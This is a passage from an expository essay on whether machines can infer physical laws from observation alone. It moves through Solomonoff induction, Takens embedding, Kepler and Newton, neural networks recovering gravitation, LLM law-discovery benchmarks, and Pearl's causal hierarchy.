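Relativity is much harder to detect. Near the Earth's surface its corrections to Newton's theory are of the order of *gR*/*c*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *R* the Earth's radius and *c* the speed of light:

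(9.8 × 6.4 × 10⁶) / (3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

The correction is a little under one part in a billion. At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen 22 millimetres by the third, and the correction to that distance is about 0.015 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. If the picture shows a scene one metre wide and is 1,000 pixels across, each pixel covers a millimetre, about 65 million times the correction. Averaging reduces random error only by the square root of the number of measurements, so the machine would need roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ independent measurements to detect the correction. Even those might not help, because the machine has to learn *g* from the film, and a very slightly different value of *g* would have much the same effect as the correction.

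titotal contrasts the film with the observations that did favour Einstein. Mercury's orbit turns by roughly 40 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory implies, which is about a hundredth of a degree, and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. The essay concludes that a machine could find the laws of physics much faster than people did but could not do it "without the actual experiments". Yet neither of these two examples is an experiment in Herschel's sense. Astronomers watched Mercury and photographed an eclipse without altering either. They needed precise measurements of the right objects, which is a different requirement from intervention.

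Commenters defended Yudkowsky on other grounds. One pointed out that general relativity and Newton's theory predict almost exactly the same motion for slow objects in weak gravity, so the film doesn't favor either theory. The commenter argued that the choice then depends on which theory is simpler, and that Newton's may seem simpler only because people learn it first. titotal replied that Newton's law takes fewer symbols and less computer code. The commenter answered that code has to run quickly, while a law of nature only has to be short to state, and that Einstein's field equations fit on one line. titotal then granted that general relativity might count as simpler for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but not for a machine that had seen only three frames. The commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim.

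Another commenter's objection applies directly to Solomonoff's method. Besides the laws of physics, a program that outputs the film has to specify that there is a camera, where it points, what planet it is on and what an apple looks like. Yudkowsky has reportedly put the laws at only about 500 bits, but the rest could take far more, and the error bound depends on the total. The method might even prefer a wrong law if it made the scene easier to describe. titotal illustrated the essay with an apple and grass to show how far appearances can mislead. They were computer graphics, and the software that made them contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

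Whether Yudkowsky's sentence is true depends on what "under consideration" means. Solomonoff's scheme gives every computable theory some weight before the first frame arrives, so in the weakest sense a machine would consider general relativity without looking at any apple. If the phrase means that the film gives the machine reason to prefer general relativity to its rivals, three frames cannot do that against Newton's theory. Any preference would have to come from the machine's prior view of which theories are simple. Yudkowsky notes that Bernhard Riemann had invented the necessary geometry before Einstein used it.

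### Decoding an unknown file

In 2022 a member of LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, turned the story into a contest. Readers received a binary file, supposedly from a friend at NASA, and had two weeks to describe the process that generated it, which they did in two days.

One reader treated each block of eight bytes as a number in the standard format computers use for decimals. All 2,095 numbers fell between −4 and 4.2, and the first few were simple decimals, starting with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. Others noticed that many numbers appeared next to their negatives. The winner saw that some were half of an earlier number (0.65 is half of 1.3) and then found the rest of the rule. The program moves along its own list. If the next two numbers, *a* and *b*, are both between −2 and 2, it adds *ab* + 1, *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* to the end. Otherwise it adds half of *a* and moves on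 by one. For example, −0.5 and 0.65 yield 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. The winner's program reproduced the file exactly.

The organizer counted this as a point in favour of intelligence but admitted that the puzzle had been too easy. The numbers were in a familiar format, and the file contained everything the program had computed, whereas scientists usually have a few measurements of a much larger system. A second puzzle, *Challenge* (2022), came from a program that was about as short as the first solution and used only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists, but took nearly ten minutes to run. The organizer said they would be "shocked if anyone solved this one", and by May 2024 nobody had posted a solution there.

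The two puzzles together show a gap between Solomonoff's bound and what anyone can do in practice. Both programs are short, so *K* is small and the ideal method would soon predict either file. But a short program can run for a long time and leave few traces in its output of how it works. Cryptographers deliberately design short programs whose output nobody can tell from coin tosses in any practical amount of time.

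A forum participant with experience of decoding file formats doubted that more data of the same kind would always help. For example, a file with 1,209,600 bytes of pressure readings could hold one reading a second from a single sensor for two weeks, or from two sensors for one week, and the unit could be kilopascals or pounds per square inch. People who decode such formats usually have the software that writes them, so they can experiment, in Herschel's sense. They enter a known date, save the file and see which bytes have changed, or they alter a byte and read the error message. These tests can rule out interpretations in minutes that collecting more files might never have ruled out.

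### Reconstructing a system from one variable

In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved that measuring just one of a system's many variables over time can be enough to reconstruct the whole system. For example, a pendulum's state consists of its angle and its speed. A photograph shows only the angle, but a second photograph taken a moment later lets us work out the speed, so two angles at different times are enough to determine the state.

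The general method is to list the measured value now and at several earlier times. If the system is deterministic and the list has more than twice as many entries as the system has dimensions, then for almost any measured variable, each list corresponds to a single state. The dimension is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to identify a state among those the system actually visits. It can be much smaller than the number of variables and need not be a whole number.

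The usual demonstration uses three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simple model of convection. Plotted together, their variables *x*, *y* and *z* trace a shape like a butterfly. ThatsMaths' *Embedding* (2021) shows that plotting *x* against its own past values gives a similar shape with the same two wings. Popovich's *Contraction versus Recurrence* (2026) identifies the hidden state from five values of *x* taken eight time steps apart. The reconstruction is correct only up to a smooth change of coordinates, so it preserves which states are near each other but does not reveal that *y* and *z* describe temperature.

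*Prediction and Inference* (2024) warns that Takens's result is "not a panacea", mainly because users have to know beforehand that the system is deterministic. They can partly check this by comparing forecasts of a series with forecasts of randomized copies that keep its rhythms but destroy any deterministic rule. When Popovich did this for a chaotic laser, the errors on the copies were about 3.9 times as large as on the real series. For the monthly sunspot record they were only 1.2 times as large. A routine calculation still gives the sunspots a dimension of about 2.3. In the 1980s and 1990s, some researchers took such figures as evidence of a simple deterministic system inside the Sun, a claim they later had to withdraw.

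The amount of data required is a harder problem. The simplest way to forecast from a record is Lorenz's method of analogues, which means finding a past moment that closely resembles the present and assuming that events will take the same course. As with Calude and Longo's two urns, the wait for a match grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, and a result by the mathematician Mark Kac gives the rate. If a system spends a fraction *p* of its time in some region, then in *M* steps it visits the region about *pM* times, so the average gap between visits is 1/*p* steps. If the region extends over a fraction *ε* of the range in each of *d* dimensions, the system is in it for a fraction of the time proportional to *ε*^*d*, and the average gap grows as (1/*ε*)^*d*. At a resolution of 5%, the gap therefore grows as 20^*d*.

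| Dimension *d* | Cases needed at 5% resolution | Length of a daily record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | about 1 year |
| 3 | 8,000 | 22 years |
| 6 | 64 million | 175,000 years |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 28 billion years |

Takens's method has the same need for data, because it too depends on the system returning close to states it has visited before. Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, conclude that it fails above about five or six dimensions. They use this to argue against Anderson, since a thousand times more data would let the method handle only two or three more dimensions at this resolution.

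The figure of 20^*d* describes how the requirement grows and is not an exact count. Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues tried the method on a toy model of the atmosphere in *The prediction of future from the past* (2012). With 21 variables, the model had a dimension of about 3.1, and a record of 100 states was long enough to find a match to within 1%. With 20 variables, the dimension was about 6.6, and ten million states were not enough. Both versions are chaotic, so the difference comes from the dimension, which determines whether a record of a given length contains a match. Chaos limits how far ahead a forecaster can predict after finding one.

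Cecconi and colleagues know of few practical successes for forecasting from past records alone, and their main example is the tides. Laplace knew the equations that govern tides, but they are too hard to solve for a real coastline. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin and George Darwin instead fitted 10 or 20 regular waves to each port's past water levels and built a machine of gears and pulleys to add them up. On the scale that matters to ships, tides have an effective dimension of only three or four. But Kelvin and Darwin took only the size and timing of each wave from the port's records. They took the frequencies from the known motions of the Moon and the Sun.

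Assumptions can greatly reduce the data needed. Popovich estimates that waiting for an analogue that matches the state of Lorenz's equations to one part in a million would take two trillion steps. A method that assumes the system behaves almost linearly over short intervals reaches the same nominal precision in 107 steps. The two precisions measure different things, as Popovich admits, so the ratio of the step counts is not a literal measure of the data saved.

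Both versions of the toy atmosphere follow the same one-line equation, and the programs that generate them differ in little more than the number of variables. Solomonoff's bound is therefore about the same for both, but finding analogues takes at least 100,000 times as much data for one as for the other. Cecconi and colleagues attribute the exponential data requirement to analysis "without any guess on the underlying dynamics". Yudkowsky's superintelligence can manage with little data because it guesses that the rule behind the data is short.

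### Hume's problem and inductive bias

The philosopher David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what could justify such a guess, a question now known as the problem of induction. People expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has. They cannot prove by logic that it will, since a world in which it stops rising involves no contradiction. Nor can they argue that the past has been a good guide to the future so far, because that argument assumes the past will continue to be a good guide.

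In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved related results, the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with an example in which someone predicts each morning, for three days, whether their oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous days. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 possible rules for predicting. One rule predicts more of the same, another predicts a change, and a third always predicts "tasty". Each of the 128 rules makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over all eight histories, every rule is wrong half the time.

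This is because, for any given rule, each pattern of hits and misses corresponds to exactly one history. For example, the history in which a rule is right, then wrong, then right consists of its first prediction, the opposite of its second, and its third. There are eight patterns and eight histories, so every rule produces each pattern once across the eight histories.

The average does not show that all methods of learning are equally good, because it treats the eight histories as equally probable, which amounts to assuming that a coin toss decides each breakfast. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this assumption makes learning impossible from the start. They do accept that no rule which takes only data as its input can succeed in every possible world. A successful learner must have an inductive bias, meaning assumptions by which it prefers some generalizations to others that fit the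 data equally well. After two tasty breakfasts, for example, "always tasty" and "tasty twice, then never again" fit equally well, so the learner needs such an assumption to choose between them.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that a bias as general as a preference for simplicity can help a great deal. Real data sets can usually be compressed, unlike the random strings that Calude and Longo considered. Goldblum and colleagues used neural networks to compress the labels in a range of data sets. Networks designed for images also did well on tables of data with no spatial structure, such as records of flight delays. The language model GPT-3 gave higher probability to sequences that short formulas can generate, and so did similar networks before any training. The same bias can therefore work in many fields, provided that new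 data are also compressible.

Hume would have asked how anyone knows that it will. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends the view that Solomonoff essentially solved the problem of induction, since his method gives every computable hypothesis some weight and assumes only that the source is computable. That is a very weak assumption for an endless stream. With a short record, though, the predictions depend heavily on which programs are short, which depends on the choice of programming language. Solomonoff's method has an inductive bias like any other, and its guarantee does not show that the bias suits the first three frames.

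Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose a more modest justification. Many standard methods take two inputs, data and a model, where the model is an explicit set of candidate rules. Mathematicians can prove that, given enough data, a method will come close to the best rule in the set, whatever the set contains. They need to prove only that the method makes good use of the assumptions it is given, not that nature is uniform. The people who know the subject are then responsible for those assumptions. Kelvin and Darwin could use astronomy to justify their tidal frequencies, and the researchers who trained a neural network to recover Newton's force from the positions of the planets also had to decide what to build into it.

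## From the positions of planets to the law of gravitation

Newton's law of gravitation is the best historical case for the view that good analysis of measurements reveals how the world works. When Newton published the law in 1687, his main evidence was a record of the positions of planets and moons, on which nobody had ever experimented. But some of the steps that led to the law depended on more than this record. Since 2022, researchers have retested some of those steps by giving the orbits to neural networks and checking whether the networks recover the law.

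### Brahe's angles and Kepler's ellipse

The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe measured the positions of the planets for more than twenty years, mostly from the island of Hven. He died in 1601, a few years before astronomers began using telescopes, but his large sextants and quadrants let him measure his best positions to within one or two arcminutes. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, or about a thirtieth of the full Moon's width. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) recounts that Johannes Kepler inherited these measurements when he succeeded Brahe as mathematician to the Emperor Rudolf II.

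Kepler began with Mars and, like earlier astronomers, used circles. He put the Sun to one side of the centre of Mars's orbit and, on the other side, a point from which Mars would seem to move at a steady rate. After fitting this model to four of Brahe's observations, he could calculate the direction of Mars as seen from the Sun to within about two arcminutes.

The model was still wrong. How far north or south Mars appears in the sky depends partly on its distance, and observations of this implied that the centre of the circle lay about halfway between the Sun and the other point. Kepler's fit had put the centre closer to the other point. When he moved it to the middle, some of the predicted directions were off by 8 arcminutes. Kepler remarked that Ptolemy, whose observations were good to only about 10 arcminutes, could have overlooked an error that small. But Kepler trusted Brahe's measurements,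 so he gave up the circle.

Brahe had recorded only the directions of the planets, so Kepler had to work out their distances. Mars takes 687 days to go round the Sun, so two observations 687 days apart show it at the same place from two different points of the Earth's orbit. The two lines of sight cross at Mars. These distances showed that the orbit is slightly narrower than a circle. Kepler tried an egg-shaped curve before he settled on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. He published it in 1609, along with the rule that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The ellipse's short diameter is only 0.4% less than its long one, so Kepler could hardly have found it with data much worse than Brahe's.

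Kepler also needed assumptions that were not in Brahe's data. The lines of sight cross at Mars only if the Earth moves and Mars returns to the same place on every circuit. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) notes that Kepler presented his book as "celestial physics" and rejected the idea that his laws were mere devices for fitting the data. He believed that a force from the Sun drives the planets, so he measured their orbits from the Sun rather than from the centre of the Earth's orbit, as Copernicus had. He wrongly thought that this force pushed the planets sideways along their paths, but the idea led him to the right reference point.

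In 1619 Kepler added a third law, which relates the planets to one another: the square of a planet's period *T* is proportional to the cube of its average distance *r* from the Sun. Jupiter, for example, is 5.20 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 years to go round, and both 5.20³ and 11.86² are about 141. A computer can find this pattern easily. *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a program that recovered the law from the periods and orbit sizes of just 13 bodies. But people had already done most of the work by turning angles and dates into periods and orbit sizes.

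### The inverse-square law

Kepler's third law leads to an inverse-square law in a few lines if we treat the orbits as circles. A planet at distance *r* covers 2π*r* in each period, so its speed is *v* = 2π*r*/*T*. A body that moves in a circle at a steady speed accelerates towards the centre by *v*²/*r*, a formula that Christiaan Huygens published in 1673 and Newton had worked out for himself. The acceleration is therefore

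*v*²/*r* = 4π²*r* / *T*²

By Kepler's third law, *T*² = *kr*³, where *k* is the same for all the planets. Substituting this gives

acceleration = 4π² / (*kr*²)

The formula for circular motion and Kepler's third law together show that Jupiter, which is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, accelerates towards the Sun 1/27 as much. *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) presents a program that combines the formula and the law in the same way.

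Real orbits are ellipses, and Newton proved that if a body moves on an ellipse and its acceleration always points to one focus, the acceleration must follow an inverse-square law. He also had a sensitive check on the exponent. If the force fell off as 1/*r*^(2+*δ*), with *δ* small, a nearly circular orbit would not quite close, and its long axis would turn by about 180° × *δ* on every circuit. With an exponent of 2.01, the axis of Mars's orbit would turn by 1.8° per circuit, or about 96° in a century. It actually turns by less than half a degree. Someone with good enough records of the planets can therefore determine the exponent very precisely without doing any experiments.

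### What Newton added from experiments

So far the result concerns only accelerations. To get from accelerations to a force between any two bodies, Newton needed his laws of motion. The second law is that force equals mass times acceleration, and the third is that when one body exerts a force on another, the second exerts an equal force on the first in the opposite direction. He supported these laws with experiments on the ground, which were ordinary interventions.

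Newton hung balls on threads ten feet long, let them swing into each other and measured how far they swung afterwards, correcting for air resistance. With steel, glass, cork and tightly wound wool, one ball gained as much momentum as the other lost. He also built two pendulums eleven feet long with identical wooden boxes as bobs, and filled the boxes with equal weights of different materials, including gold, glass, salt, water and wheat. The two pendulums swung in time. He judged that he would have noticed a difference of one part in a thousand in the ratio of weight to mass.

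With these results he could complete the argument. Since the acceleration at a given distance does not depend on what the planet is made of, the Sun's pull on a planet must be proportional to the planet's mass. By the third law the planet pulls the Sun equally hard, and the same reasoning makes that pull proportional to the Sun's mass. The force between masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ is then

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

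where *G* is a constant.

Newton also had to show that this force is the one that makes things fall on Earth. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so if the Earth's pull weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon's acceleration should be 1/60², or 1/3,600, of a falling stone's. A stone accelerates by 9.8 metres per second per second, and dividing by 3,600 gives 0.0027. The formula 4π²*r*/*T*², where *r* is the radius of the Moon's orbit and *T* is its period, also gives 0.0027. The Moon therefore falls about as far towards the Earth in a minute as a stone falls in a second. For the stone, Newton used a value that Huygens had measured with pendulums.

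Newton applied the third law beyond what the experiments covered. Roger Cotes, who edited the second edition of Newton's book, objected in 1713 that the law was secure only for bodies that touch. To apply it to the Sun and a planet, Newton had to assume that they attract each other and that nothing unseen pushes the planet inwards.

It is also hard to show that the experiments were indispensable. Kepler's third law implies that planets of different composition accelerate equally at equal distances, and Newton used Jupiter's moons to argue the same point. Anyone who watches fruit drop can estimate the acceleration of falling bodies. Later astronomers could check Newton's third law from the way Jupiter and Saturn disturb each other. So a very patient observer might have assembled the whole case from observation alone. Newton got the laws of motion sooner and more accurately by experimenting,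 and then applied them to the planets, where he could not experiment.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Under Newton's law the planets also attract one another, so their orbits depart slightly from Kepler's ellipses. William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. By the 1840s it was more than an arcminute away from its calculated position, even though the calculation included the pull of the known planets. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris assumed that the law was right and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the discrepancy. John Couch Adams in Cambridge did a similar calculation. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin searched for the planet at Le Verrier's request and found Neptune that night, within a degree of the predicted position.

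But Le Verrier's calculation put the planet about a fifth too far from the Sun and gave it about twice its actual mass. The motion of Uranus determined the unknown planet's direction in the sky much better than its distance or mass.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the long axis of Mercury's orbit turned by 38 arcseconds a century more than the known planets could explain. Simon Newcomb later revised the figure to 43. At that rate, the discrepancy takes about 140 years to reach one arcminute (60 arcseconds). Le Verrier made the same inference as before and proposed a planet, or a group of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and the proposed planet became known as Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, especially during eclipses, but never confirmed a sighting.

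In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall changed the law and left the list of planets alone. If gravity falls off with an exponent of 2.00000016, the axis of Mercury's orbit turns by the missing 43 arcseconds. Hall's law fitted Mercury perfectly, but it failed for the Moon. In 1915 Albert Einstein derived the extra turning per orbit from general relativity:

6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²))

Here *M* is the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* half the long diameter of the orbit and *e* its eccentricity, a measure of how elongated it is. The formula left Einstein no constant to adjust, and for Mercury it gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century.

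Le Verrier reasoned equally well both times. A mismatch between prediction and observation shows that the law, the list of bodies or the measurements are wrong, but not which. Vulcan, Hall's exponent and Einstein's theory could each account for Mercury's observed motion. Astronomers chose between them by searching for Vulcan, checking the Moon's motion and, in 1919, photographing stars near the eclipsed Sun. More records of Mercury would not have helped much. Astronomers knew to make these other observations because the rival theories predicted different results for them.

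### Recovering the formula with a neural network

Computer scientists have tried to automate this kind of discovery since the 1970s. Their main tool is symbolic regression. In ordinary regression, the analyst chooses a formula and the computer adjusts the numbers in it, whereas in symbolic regression the computer also searches for the formula. It combines variables and constants with operations such as addition and division, keeps the combinations that fit the data well for their length, changes them at random and repeats. The search is slow because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length.

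Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, made the search manageable by first training a neural network on 30 years of positions, at half-hour intervals, for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons). For each of the 465 pairs, the network calculated a vector from the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number per body. It added up the vectors for each body, divided the sum by that body's number and compared the result with the body's actual acceleration. They then ran symbolic regression on the part of the network that calculated the vectors. After testing more than a hundred million formulas, the program gave the highest score to Newton's law of gravitation.

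The adjustable numbers turned out to be the masses, with an average error of about 9%. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network they had extracted it from. Some masses, such as those of Mercury and Venus, remained uncertain. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, and these two planets have no moons, so their masses can be inferred only from their faint effects on other bodies.

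Lemos and colleagues built much of Newton's physics into the network. They made the two arrows for each pair equal and opposite, which is Newton's third law, and divided by a mass to get an acceleration, which is the second. They also assumed that the law is the same everywhere and in every direction. They acknowledge this and write that nobody can discover a theory without some such assumptions. Brahe's positions were raw measurements, but NASA calculates its positions from a model of the solar system that includes gravity and is fitted to telescope, radar and spacecraft observations. The network therefore recovered a law that had helped to produce its data.

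Still, the comparison with Newton is fair, because he did not get his laws of motion from the planetary tables either. The program found the same formula he did when given roughly the principles he started with. *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) reports a similar result for 308 bodies, in which a program still selected the inverse-square law when tested on 31 bodies that it had not used for fitting. According to the review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), an earlier version of the method also produced a previously unknown formula, for the concentration of dark matter in a detailed simulation.

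### Accurate forecasts without a law

A network without built-in laws of motion may learn to forecast orbits without learning the law of gravitation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. They converted each coordinate into one of 7,000 symbols, called tokens, which gave 20 billion tokens of training data. The network had 109 million adjustable parameters, and its only task was to predict the next token.

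It did this very well, with an *R*² above 0.9999 on systems it had not seen, where 1 means perfect prediction. A high *R*² is easy to reach here because planets move little between observations. Judging by the reported errors, simply repeating the last position would give about 0.998. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that method's, and it could continue an orbit accurately for 100 steps.

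To find out what the transformer had learned, Vafa and colleagues devised an inductive bias probe, which reveals a learner's assumptions through the guesses it makes after a few examples. In Newton's mechanics, how a system moves depends on its state, meaning the positions, velocities and masses of its bodies. They made 100 small data sets, each based on a different simple function of the state, and trained a separate copy of the transformer a little further on each. If the transformer had organised orbits by their state, each copy should have made similar predictions for orbits in similar states. But the copies often made different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

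The researchers then trained the transformer further to predict the force on a planet, and used symbolic regression to find the formula behind its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three did not contain the distance at all. In one of these, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is a mass. As a control, the researchers gave the true states to a simple method that predicts the force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression then recovered Newton's law all five times, so the procedure works when the states are available.

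Positions alone can hardly reveal a light planet's mass, on which the force depends. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from every test orbit in the training data, so that only the distance still varied. When they repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, whose effects on each other are visible, the formula was *m*₁/*e*^*r*.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest an explanation. Transformers trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal ones. When the researchers trained the networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had pieces of the wrong colour but still allowed exactly the right next moves. The networks had kept only enough information for the task they were trained on. A model that forecasts orbits may similarly predict positions without representing a force, just as Kepler's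 first model of Mars gave the planet's directions to within two arcminutes using the wrong orbit.

### The dispute over what the network contains

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and attributed the failure to the further training. They left the network unchanged and estimated the force with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activity in one layer. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After further training by Vafa and colleagues' method, the correlation was 0.05. The extra training data contained only stars of one solar mass, and the network had lost some of its information about speed and distance.

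This weakens the claim that the network contained nothing like a force, but it does not show that the network contained Newton's law. The readings were off by about 25% on average, and symbolic regression on them produced an inverse-square term plus a leftover expression. Vafa and colleagues had also pointed out that it may be possible to read many quantities from a network, and that a probe does not show which of them the network uses.

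Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the original training. Their first explanation was that positions were represented as tokens. The tokens for two neighbouring positions start out as unrelated as any other two, so the network must learn from examples that they are close together. In Vafa and colleagues' trained network, the best linear estimate of the true coordinates from the token representations had an *R*² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Such errors in position make it hard for a network to learn a law that depends on distance.

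Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own transformers ordinary numbers as coordinates. Small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew away, but adding a little random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this. With the best settings, numbers gave better forecasts than tokens. The force still did not appear clearly until they changed the context length, the number of past positions the network can use.

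| | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| *R*² for reading the force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| *R*² for reading the shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Forecasts | less accurate | more accurate |

When the network had a long context, it represented the orbit as Kepler did, by the size, shape and orientation of an ellipse. A network given only two positions represented the force, as Newton did. The network that used the ellipse made better forecasts, because noise affects a curve fitted to many points less than a calculation based on two. If the researchers had judged the networks by their forecasts alone, they would have preferred the one that did not clearly represent the force.

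The restriction to two positions supplies more physics than it may seem to. For short time steps Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the network can get them from its input by simple arithmetic. It then only has to compute the acceleration, so a network that forecasts well from two positions almost has to represent it. Two positions are enough because of Newton's second law and because every star in the simulation had the same mass. If the masses differed, two positions would show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly the star pulls on it.

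Liu and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their networks did not produce an equation, and a linear probe can find a force only if someone knows to look for one. The data were simulated orbits of a single planet around a fixed star. The experiment shows that modest assumptions can determine whether a network represents an ellipse or a force, but the researchers knew in advance which one they wanted. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) raises a similar doubt about a model of Mars's orbit that has an ellipse and the area law built in, since those assumptions arguably contain some of Kepler's insight.

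In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the tokens and the transformer's size the same, but also trained the network to estimate each planet's angular momentum. This quantity stays constant along an orbit, which is Kepler's area law in modern terms. With the added task, the average squared error of the network's forecasts over 128 steps fell from 1.08 to 0.14 square astronomical units, where one unit is the Earth's distance from the Sun. The 1.08 figure is imprecise because it varied greatly between training runs.

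More accurate forecasts did not always follow physical laws more closely. When Christou and colleagues gave another network a component for comparing bodies in pairs, the squared error in its predicted positions fell from 0.20 to 0.06, but the angular momentum of its planets, which should stay constant under Kepler's second law, drifted about a third more.

### Current language models in invented worlds

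A language model that produces Newton's law from a table of orbits is weak evidence that such models can infer laws from data, because the law appears many times in its training text. Researchers therefore test these models on unfamiliar formulas or in simulated worlds with different physics.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. In one version, the models received a fixed set of data and had to propose a formula. GPT-6 did best, and on average its formulas fitted new data about as well as the best published ones. Huang and colleagues also checked whether each formula made scientific sense. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more scientifically valid in only 53.6% of comparisons, little better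 than chance. In nuclear physics, for example, one model's best-fitting formula contained a peak that does not exist.

In the other version, the models started without data and queried a simulator whose hidden law was a published formula with new terms added. On a scale where 50 represents the published formula and 100 the complete hidden law, GPT-6 scored 72 on average and the next best model scored 59.

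*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 22 worlds with unusual forces, where the models could place particles and watch them move. To pass, a model had to predict new motions and explain them correctly. The best models passed about half the worlds. They consistently failed where they had to infer something hidden, such as an invisible type of particle, the kind of inference that led Le Verrier to Neptune. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations. When the researchers replaced the models' chosen experiments with random ones, it made little difference to the open-source models, so they were apparently not choosing informative experiments.

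All these models were told that there was a law to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and invited them to explore, without mentioning a hidden law. One law of physics was different in 14 of the 15 scenes. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to look for an altered law and gave it a clue, the figure rose to 28.6%.

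GPT-6 Astra's reports passed a check for claims that went beyond its experiments in 97.6% of runs, but they usually did not state a complete law. In one scene, it established that two red balls attracted each other but did not work out how the attraction changed with distance.

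## Inferring causes from patterns of correlation

Newton could determine the exponent in his law of gravitation from records of the planets, because a different exponent would have produced different orbits. Passive data are less informative about causes, because different causal structures can produce exactly the same measurements, even when there are only two variables.

### Two variables and three explanations

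Suppose a machine has two indicator lights, X and Y. Each is on half the time, and they agree 90% of the time. Anyone who logs them for long enough will arrive at these percentages:

| | Y off | Y on |
|---|---|---|
| X off | 45% | 5% |
| X on | 5% | 45% |

At least three mechanisms would produce this table. In one, a coin toss inside the machine sets X, and Y copies X nine times out of ten and otherwise does the opposite. In another, the coin toss sets Y, and X copies Y in the same way. In the third, the coin toss sets a hidden switch. X always copies the switch, Y copies it nine times out of ten, and neither light affects the other. In each case both lights are on with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the other three entries match too.

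The mechanisms differ only when someone reaches in and holds X on:

| Mechanism | Chance that Y is on when X happens to be on | Chance that Y is on under do(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A hidden switch drives both | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The log does limit the probability that Y is on under do(X = 1) to between 0.45 and 0.95. X is on half the time anyway, and Y is on in 90% of those cases. Holding X on changes nothing in them, so Y must be on at least 45% of the time. In the other half, X would have been off, and the log doesn't show what Y would have done if X had been on. Y could be on in none of those cases or all of them, which adds anywhere from 0 to 0.5. A longer log would not narrow the range.

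### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates them with an invented drug. A quarter of patients have natural resistance to a disease. Most resistant patients also have high blood pressure, and none of the others do. Doctors usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure and withhold it from the rest. Among patients who take it, the drug saves all those with resistance and kills all those without.

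At the level of seeing, the drug looks excellent, since 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. The level of doing concerns what would happen if someone changed the treatment. If every patient got the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody got it. The level of imagining concerns what would have happened to particular patients under a different treatment. Only about 2% of those who went untreated and died would have lived if they had taken the drug, while 89% of those who went untreated and survived would have died. No experiment can check these last figures directly, because nobody can go back and treat the same patients differently.

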